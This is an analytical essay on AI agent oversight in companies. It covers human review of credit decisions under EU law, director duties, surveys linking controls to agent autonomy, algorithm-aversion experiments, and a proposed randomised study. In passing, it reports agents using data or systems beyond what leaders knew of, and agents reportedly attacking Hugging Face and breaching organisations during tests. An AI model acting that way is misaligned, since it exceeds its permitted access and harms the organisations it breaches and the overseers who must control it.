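The agent has been treating parental-leave pay as a permanent fall in income and recommending refusal for people who could afford the loan. A trained credit officer who saw the payslips would probably have noticed the error after a few cases. The reviewers saw only a score and a recommendation, and confirmed them.

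The lender would have breached Article 26 even if the agent had made no mistakes, because the reviewers lacked the competence, training and authority that the article requires. The article does not mention time, but a regulator could reasonably treat a review time of 1.8 minutes as a failure to give reviewers the necessary support. The approval records would help to prove the breach because they show how quickly the reviewers worked and how rarely they disagreed with the agent.

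If a careful review takes nine minutes, the lender needs ten trained reviewers to examine every application. Two reviewers can examine 80 a day. Article 26 would let the lender carefully review only some applications, but EU data protection law separately restricts fully automated credit refusals, so the lender could not simply stop reviewing refusals.

Whether the directors met their duty depends on what they knew. Suppose the lender's parent company is a Delaware corporation, and its compliance chief told the board that two untrained people were confirming 400 decisions a day. If the directors consciously did nothing, shareholders could argue that the board had ignored a warning of illegal conduct. If the board had never arranged to hear about lending compliance at all, the case would resemble *Marchand*. But if the directors had asked whether qualified people were checking the agent's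 work, and management had falsely said yes, the directors would probably have met their duty even though the lender had failed to meet its own.

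## Whether oversight makes organisations more willing to expand AI

A board may insist on oversight to avoid fines and lawsuits. Advisers often give a second reason, that good oversight makes a company more willing to give AI more to do. A&O Shearman, for example, writes that good governance "speeds up adoption". If so, the finance director should welcome tighter controls on the invoice agent, because they would help her get permission for it to pay suppliers.

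### Three explanations for the same pattern

Surveys often find that companies with better oversight also use or trust AI more. Oversight may be the cause, since a board takes less risk in letting an agent pay suppliers if staff can monitor and stop it.

But success with agents may also lead to oversight. A company whose agents already save money can afford monitoring software and people to run it, and a company with hundreds of agents has to automate its controls because it cannot hire enough reviewers. Or good management may lead to both success and oversight. A finance department with accurate supplier records can write payment limits more easily, and its agent will make fewer mistakes.

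The difference matters to a board deciding whether to pay for more controls. If oversight makes companies more willing to expand AI, new controls should lead to expansion. If success or good management is the real cause, the controls may still prevent losses, but they won't make the company more willing to expand.

A&O Shearman's evidence cannot distinguish between these explanations. A&O Shearman cites a survey by the accounting firm KPMG of more than 2,100 senior leaders, in which 11% said they were turning AI into measurable results at scale. Of that 11%, over 80% said they had the governance to manage AI risk at that scale. A&O Shearman does not give the share for the other 89%. If it is similar, the survey shows no link between governance and results.

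### EY's survey of 1,754 leaders

EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) compares two groups of organisations. EY and the research firm Oxford Economics surveyed 1,606 top executives and 148 senior government officials between 17 July and 19 August 2026. All worked at organisations that use AI agents and have annual revenue or budgets of at least $250 million.

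Only 6%, or about 105 organisations, said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect errors and recover from them. Leaders in this group were more likely to trust agents to act without prior human approval on financial transactions (54% against 33%) and regulatory filings (46% against 24%).

EY found that the leaders with the best controls were the most willing to do without approval gates. This fits the view that limits and monitoring can replace routine sign-off, and the view that agents should get more authority as controls prove effective. It is not evidence that approval gates make companies more willing to expand AI.

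The 21-point gap on transactions is imprecise because the smaller group has only 105 organisations. If EY had drawn its respondents at random, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 11 to 31 points, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But EY did not weight the results to match any wider population of companies.

Some leaders evidently trust agents to do work that their organisations do not let agents do. In EY's figures, about 34% of all the leaders trusted agents to handle transactions without prior approval, but only 21% of the organisations let agents initiate financial transactions.

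Another problem is that the same person described both the controls and the trust. An optimistic executive may overrate both, so the two could be linked even if the controls did nothing. Monte Carlo's *Two-thirds (64%) of Enterprise Leaders and Engineers Rushed AI Agents* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. The company, which sells monitoring software, surveyed 260 engineering leaders and engineers at large organisations. Among the leaders, 62% reported automatic rollbacks or shutdown switches for agents, compared with 52% of the people who build the agents. Of the most senior leaders, 82% said they had clear authority to intervene, yet half had discovered an agent using data or systems they did not know about.

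One of EY's findings supports the view that oversight makes organisations more willing to expand AI. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action by an agent, 77% of those with the full set of controls stopped every incorrect action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. A board has good reason to trust an agent more if the company reliably stops its mistakes. The true difference may be larger, because organisations with poor detection may not know about some of the errors that got through. EY did not measure how serious the errors were.

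Good management could still explain the whole gap. The table below describes 1,000 imaginary companies in which controls have no effect on trust. Well-run companies are more likely to have full controls and, separately, more likely to trust their agents.

| | Companies | With full controls | Trust agents with payments, with or without full controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well run | 300 | 45 | 64% |
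| Others | 700 | 14 | 21% |

Suppose that 59 of 1,000 companies (6%) have full controls, and that 54% of those 59 trust their agents with payments, compared with 33% of the other 941. These percentages match EY's, but the gap could arise because most companies with full controls are well run, even if adding controls to any of the companies would change nothing. EY acknowledges that its comparisons show correlation and not causation. It also sells consulting and assurance services, so it would benefit if companies took the link as a reason to buy controls.

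### IBM's claim about the number of agents

IBM Institute for Business Value's *Redefining the tech leader's mandate* (2026), a survey of 2,000 technology executives between January and April 2026, found a much larger difference. Organisations with what IBM calls "orchestrated control" had deployed 16 times as many agents as those that relied on manual governance. Under orchestrated control, limits, logging, monitoring and shutdown procedures are built into the technical systems, and different teams are responsible for different parts of them.

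IBM scored each organisation's governance on seven features: ownership, access controls, activity monitoring, ways to override the agent, risk assessment before launch, rollback procedures and formal governance frameworks. A high score therefore indicates something closer to human-on-the-loop oversight, in which people can step in, than to an absence of human oversight.

It is especially plausible here that success led to oversight. A company can manage ten agents with meetings and a spreadsheet, but with 1,600 it will either build automatic controls or lose track of them. Company size could matter too. The organisations had between 250 and 800,000 employees, and IBM's account of its method does not mention adjusting for size when comparing numbers of agents.

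The multiple also depends on which organisations IBM compares. Those that combined built-in control with flexible infrastructure and disciplined AI spending had 2.6 times as many agents, which is still a large difference but far below 16. IBM warns that these associations do not prove direct causality. Even if built-in control did lead companies to run more agents, they might not have given those agents more authority, since a company can run hundreds of agents that only search documents.

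### Whether companies wait for oversight

If oversight were a firm condition for expansion, companies without adequate oversight would wait. A later IBM survey asked executives what they do when their oversight is inadequate. For IBM's *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite*, the research firm Censuswide questioned 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates between 14 and 24 September 2026.

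When organisations want to deploy AI faster than governance and compliance are ready for, 56% continue within agreed risk limits while governance catches up, and 33% delay deployment until governance is ready. This suggests that only about a third of companies treat governance as a firm condition of deployment.

But "within agreed risk limits" still describes a kind of condition. Suppose the finance director wants the agent to handle invoices with no purchase order before the compliance team has finished testing the monitor. The company could let the agent process those invoices up to $1,000 each until the tests are done. Supporters of preset limits would call that responsible, but a company whose executives had merely agreed that the risk seemed acceptable would have no real limit. IBM's published figures do not distinguish between these two kinds of company. Only 37% of the executives said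 their organisation had a formal, board-reviewed estimate of the financial risk from gaps in AI governance, so in many companies the board may not know what the limits protect.

The executives also disagreed about what they would need before agents could make decisions without human approval at each step, and no single form of oversight looks like a general requirement. The most common answer, at 33%, was a legal or contractual framework for the vendor's liability. Defined thresholds for escalating to a person came up in 32% of answers, monitoring and audit trails in 30%, and the ability to halt agents immediately across the organisation in 29%.

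Incidents do not always lead to stricter rules either. In the same survey, 80% of executives said an AI-related incident had reached their board or top executives in the past year, but only 40% of those organisations changed a governance policy or framework in response. Market Business News points out that the others may have responded in other ways, such as training or software changes. It also notes that IBM sells AI technology and consulting, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

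Other surveys also suggest that companies often expand their use of agents before oversight is in place. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 business and IT leaders in 24 countries for a report published in January 2026. Only 21% said they had a mature governance model for agents, which Deloitte says includes clear limits on what agents may decide alone, live monitoring and audit trails. But 74% expected their company to use agents at least moderately by 2027. So at least 53% expected this level of use without yet having mature governance, though some may build it in time. Deloitte also says that companies succeeding with agents start with low-risk uses and expand deliberately, but the published summary gives no figures comparing them with other companies.

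In Monte Carlo's survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation had deployed agents before it felt fully prepared. Among the engineers who build agents, 36% could not disable or roll back a failing one within minutes.

Caylent's *98% of Enterprise Leaders Would Let AI Agents Run Production* (2026) reports on 200 leaders in the US and Canada, 98% of whom said there were specific conditions under which they would let agents change live systems by themselves. Caylent, which sells cloud services, takes the result as a sign that willingness is not the problem. But agreeing that some conditions would be enough does not commit leaders to letting agents do this, and the 98% could include a leader who would first require a year without a single error.

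A survey by Dynatrace, another vendor of monitoring software, comes closer to describing practice. Help Net Security's *Agentic AI edges closer to everyday production use* (2026) reports that people at the surveyed organisations verify more than two-thirds of agents' decisions, and that many teams treat being able to see what agents are doing as a prerequisite for wider use. In an earlier survey of 603 leaders, from July 2025, 39% restricted agents to supervised uses or work outside the core business (Fortune, 2025). Workato, which sells automation software, and Amazon Web Services sponsored that survey. Supervision may be what makes any use acceptable to these companies, but neither survey establishes that more supervision would lead them to expand.

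### A sudden fall in willingness

The clearest sign of a change in willingness comes from two surveys by the technology publication VentureBeat on production changes, meaning changes to code or settings in live systems. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that in August 2026, 56% of respondents whose organisations deploy autonomous agents either allowed some production changes based on automated tests alone or were building towards it within a year, down from 75% in July.

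The 56% in August includes the 24% who were still working towards allowing such changes, as well as the 32% who already allowed them for specific low-risk agents or changes. The share who expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% in July to 42% in August.

Both samples were small. The August survey had 140 respondents, of whom 16% had no autonomous agents, leaving about 118. Renascence puts the July sample at 108 enterprises. If a similar share of those had no agents, and both samples were random, the 95% confidence interval for the 19-point fall would run from about 6 to 32 points. But the samples were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part, and the interval does not account for differences in who answered.

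Plumb considers one such difference, the share of respondents who make the final decision on buying AI, which rose from 44% in July to 53% in August. This should have raised the total, because buyers were more permissive in July. That month, 88% of buyers with agents allowed unreviewed changes or planned to, which implies about 65% for everyone else with agents, if buyers made up the same share of respondents with agents as of all respondents. With August's mix and July's opinions, the total would have been about 77%. Instead it fell, and the figure for buyers dropped to 61%.

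Another of VentureBeat's results suggests that the two groups differed in other ways. The share of respondents using OpenAI's tools for testing agents was 31% in July and 59% in August. Companies rarely adopt testing software that fast, so the August respondents probably included more organisations that already used OpenAI's tools. The groups may also have differed in industry or attitude to risk. Because the two surveys questioned separate groups, Plumb goes too far in concluding that the findings point to a meaningful shift within the surveyed organisations.

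Alarming news may also have contributed. According to OpenAI's incident report, its agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during tests. Executives who read about this had reason to want a person to approve agents' changes. This explanation works only if most of the July respondents answered before the news reached them. Plumb rules out one later event, a widely discussed essay of 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, but says the data do not establish a cause.

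Companies' own failures do not seem to have the same effect as alarming news might. VentureBeat's *Agentic reliability and evaluations*, a summary of the July results, reports that companies whose agents had passed internal tests and then failed customers trusted automated tests less, but were moving faster to remove human review. It interprets this as failure leading companies to expand autonomy faster. It seems more likely that greater autonomy leads to more failures, since companies that give their agents more freedom have more chances to see them fail.

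If the August fall was real, low willingness to expand led to more oversight, because companies that lost confidence in their agents planned to keep more human approval. A survey taken at that point could find that the companies with the most sign-off were the least willing to expand, even if sign-off was helping, just as people who take medicine are often in worse health than people who don't.

### What experiments on control have found

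Experiments can avoid this problem because the researchers decide who gets control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' results on a standardised test. Participants earned more for accurate forecasts and could use either their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three-quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to ten percentile points.

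A second experiment varied how much participants could adjust the model's forecasts. People who could change them by only two points chose the model about as often as people who could change them by ten. They seemed to want some control without caring much about the amount. People who could adjust the model also made better forecasts, mainly because they used it more and it forecast better than they did.

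Gubaydullina, Judek and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Different Kinds of Influence on an Algorithm in Its Forecasting Process*, confirmed that people use an algorithm more when they can change its output. Letting them influence its inputs helped much less. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, mostly confirmed the effect of adjusting the output, though they had some difficulty reproducing it. Letting people choose the type of algorithm also made them more willing to use it, but letting them choose its inputs did not, and both kinds of control together worked no better than one.

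These experiments support human sign-off more strongly than EY's survey does, because a controller who can edit a payment before approving it has control over the output. Setting limits in advance is closer to controlling how the system works, and the experimental results on that are mixed. A controller who only caps the payments the agent can make unattended may therefore feel less comfortable with it than one who can correct each payment, even if the cap prevents larger losses.

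It should worry a board that letting people make tiny adjustments made them almost as willing to use the model as letting them make large ones. In the experiments, this willingness improved results because the model performed better than the people. If an agent makes more mistakes than the clerks it replaces, a control that does very little could still make people willing to use it, leaving the company worse off. Review by people who miss most of an agent's errors may be such a control.

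### Why a board may choose differently

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, the same person decided whether to use the model, adjusted its forecasts and received the payment. At a company, different people have these roles. The controller adjusts the payments, management or the board decides how much authority the agent gets, and shareholders bear most of the loss if it fails.

Directors do not correct the agent themselves, as the controller does. They read a report, and their confidence depends on whether they believe the person who wrote it. A controller who likes being able to change payments may use the agent for everything she is allowed to, while the board may refuse to raise the limit because the reports show her correcting the agent every day.

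The participants also compared the model with their own forecasts, and many people overrate their own judgement. Directors instead compare the agent with clerks whose work they have never done, or with a competitor that already uses agents. Directors decide as a group, so one worried member of the audit committee can hold up a proposal that the others like. Their legal duties could also make them value a record of approvals even if the approvals catch few errors.

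The experiments involved laboratory participants and online workers making small forecasts, not directors making decisions about company money. They are good evidence that control can change an individual's willingness to use an algorithm. The comparison is reasonably close for the controller who decides how much work to pass to the invoice agent within limits already set, but much weaker for a board deciding whether to change those limits.

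### A study that could settle the question

A company with many business units could test whether oversight makes organisations more willing to expand AI by introducing it in stages. Suppose a group has 24 subsidiaries that all use the same invoice agent. Every quarter for a year, it gives six more subsidiaries, chosen at random, a staff-tested shutdown procedure and a monitor that holds suspicious payments, until all 24 have both.

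The board would set one ceiling for the whole group, for example $10,000 per payment. Below it, each subsidiary's finance chief would decide how large a payment the agent may make by itself. The researchers would record the share of invoices the agent pays unattended, which measures what managers do instead of what they tell a survey. The effect of oversight is then

effect = change in subsidiaries with the new controls − change in subsidiaries still waiting

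If the unattended share rises from 30% to 50% in subsidiaries with the controls, and from 30% to 38% in those still waiting for them, the estimated effect is 12 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison would give 20. Comparing the two groups also accounts for events such as the July incidents or the release of a better model, because these affect both groups at the same time. Introducing the controls in random order makes the best-run subsidiaries no more likely than others to get them first.

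*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) examined a similar staggered introduction of recruitment tests at 15 companies, though the companies had not randomised the order. New employees stayed longer where managers had test results, but managers who overruled the tests more often ended up with employees who left sooner. The invoice study should also record errors and losses, because a finance chief might give the agent more work and then introduce errors by changing correct payments.

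The design has weaknesses. Finance chiefs who know the controls are coming may put off expanding AI until they arrive, which would make the effect look larger than it is, so the group should announce each subsidiary's date only shortly beforehand. Colleagues at different subsidiaries also talk to one another. And once every subsidiary has the controls, none is left for comparison, so any effect that takes more than a year to appear would be hard to measure.

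The group could also use an approval gate in half of the subsidiaries and limits with monitoring in the other half. This would test which kind of oversight makes managers more willing to expand AI, which neither EY's survey nor the laboratory experiments can show for companies.

A study of boards would need many companies, because each has only one board. An audit firm could offer to install and test controls for free, for randomly chosen clients this year and for the others next year, then record whether each board or its committee approved wider use. If the true difference were as large as EY's 54% versus 33%, about 84 companies in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting it. If it were half as large, the study would need about 330 in each group for the same chance.

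It would be cheaper to send several hundred directors the same proposal for an invoice agent with randomly varied details. Some would read that a person approves every payment, and others that the company relies on limits and monitoring. Some would also read that 20% of planted errors were caught in tests, and others 60%. Directors' answers to an imaginary proposal may differ from their votes on a real one. But if they approved the version with human sign-off just as readily at 20% as at 60%, they would be supporting sign-off regardless of how many errors it caught.
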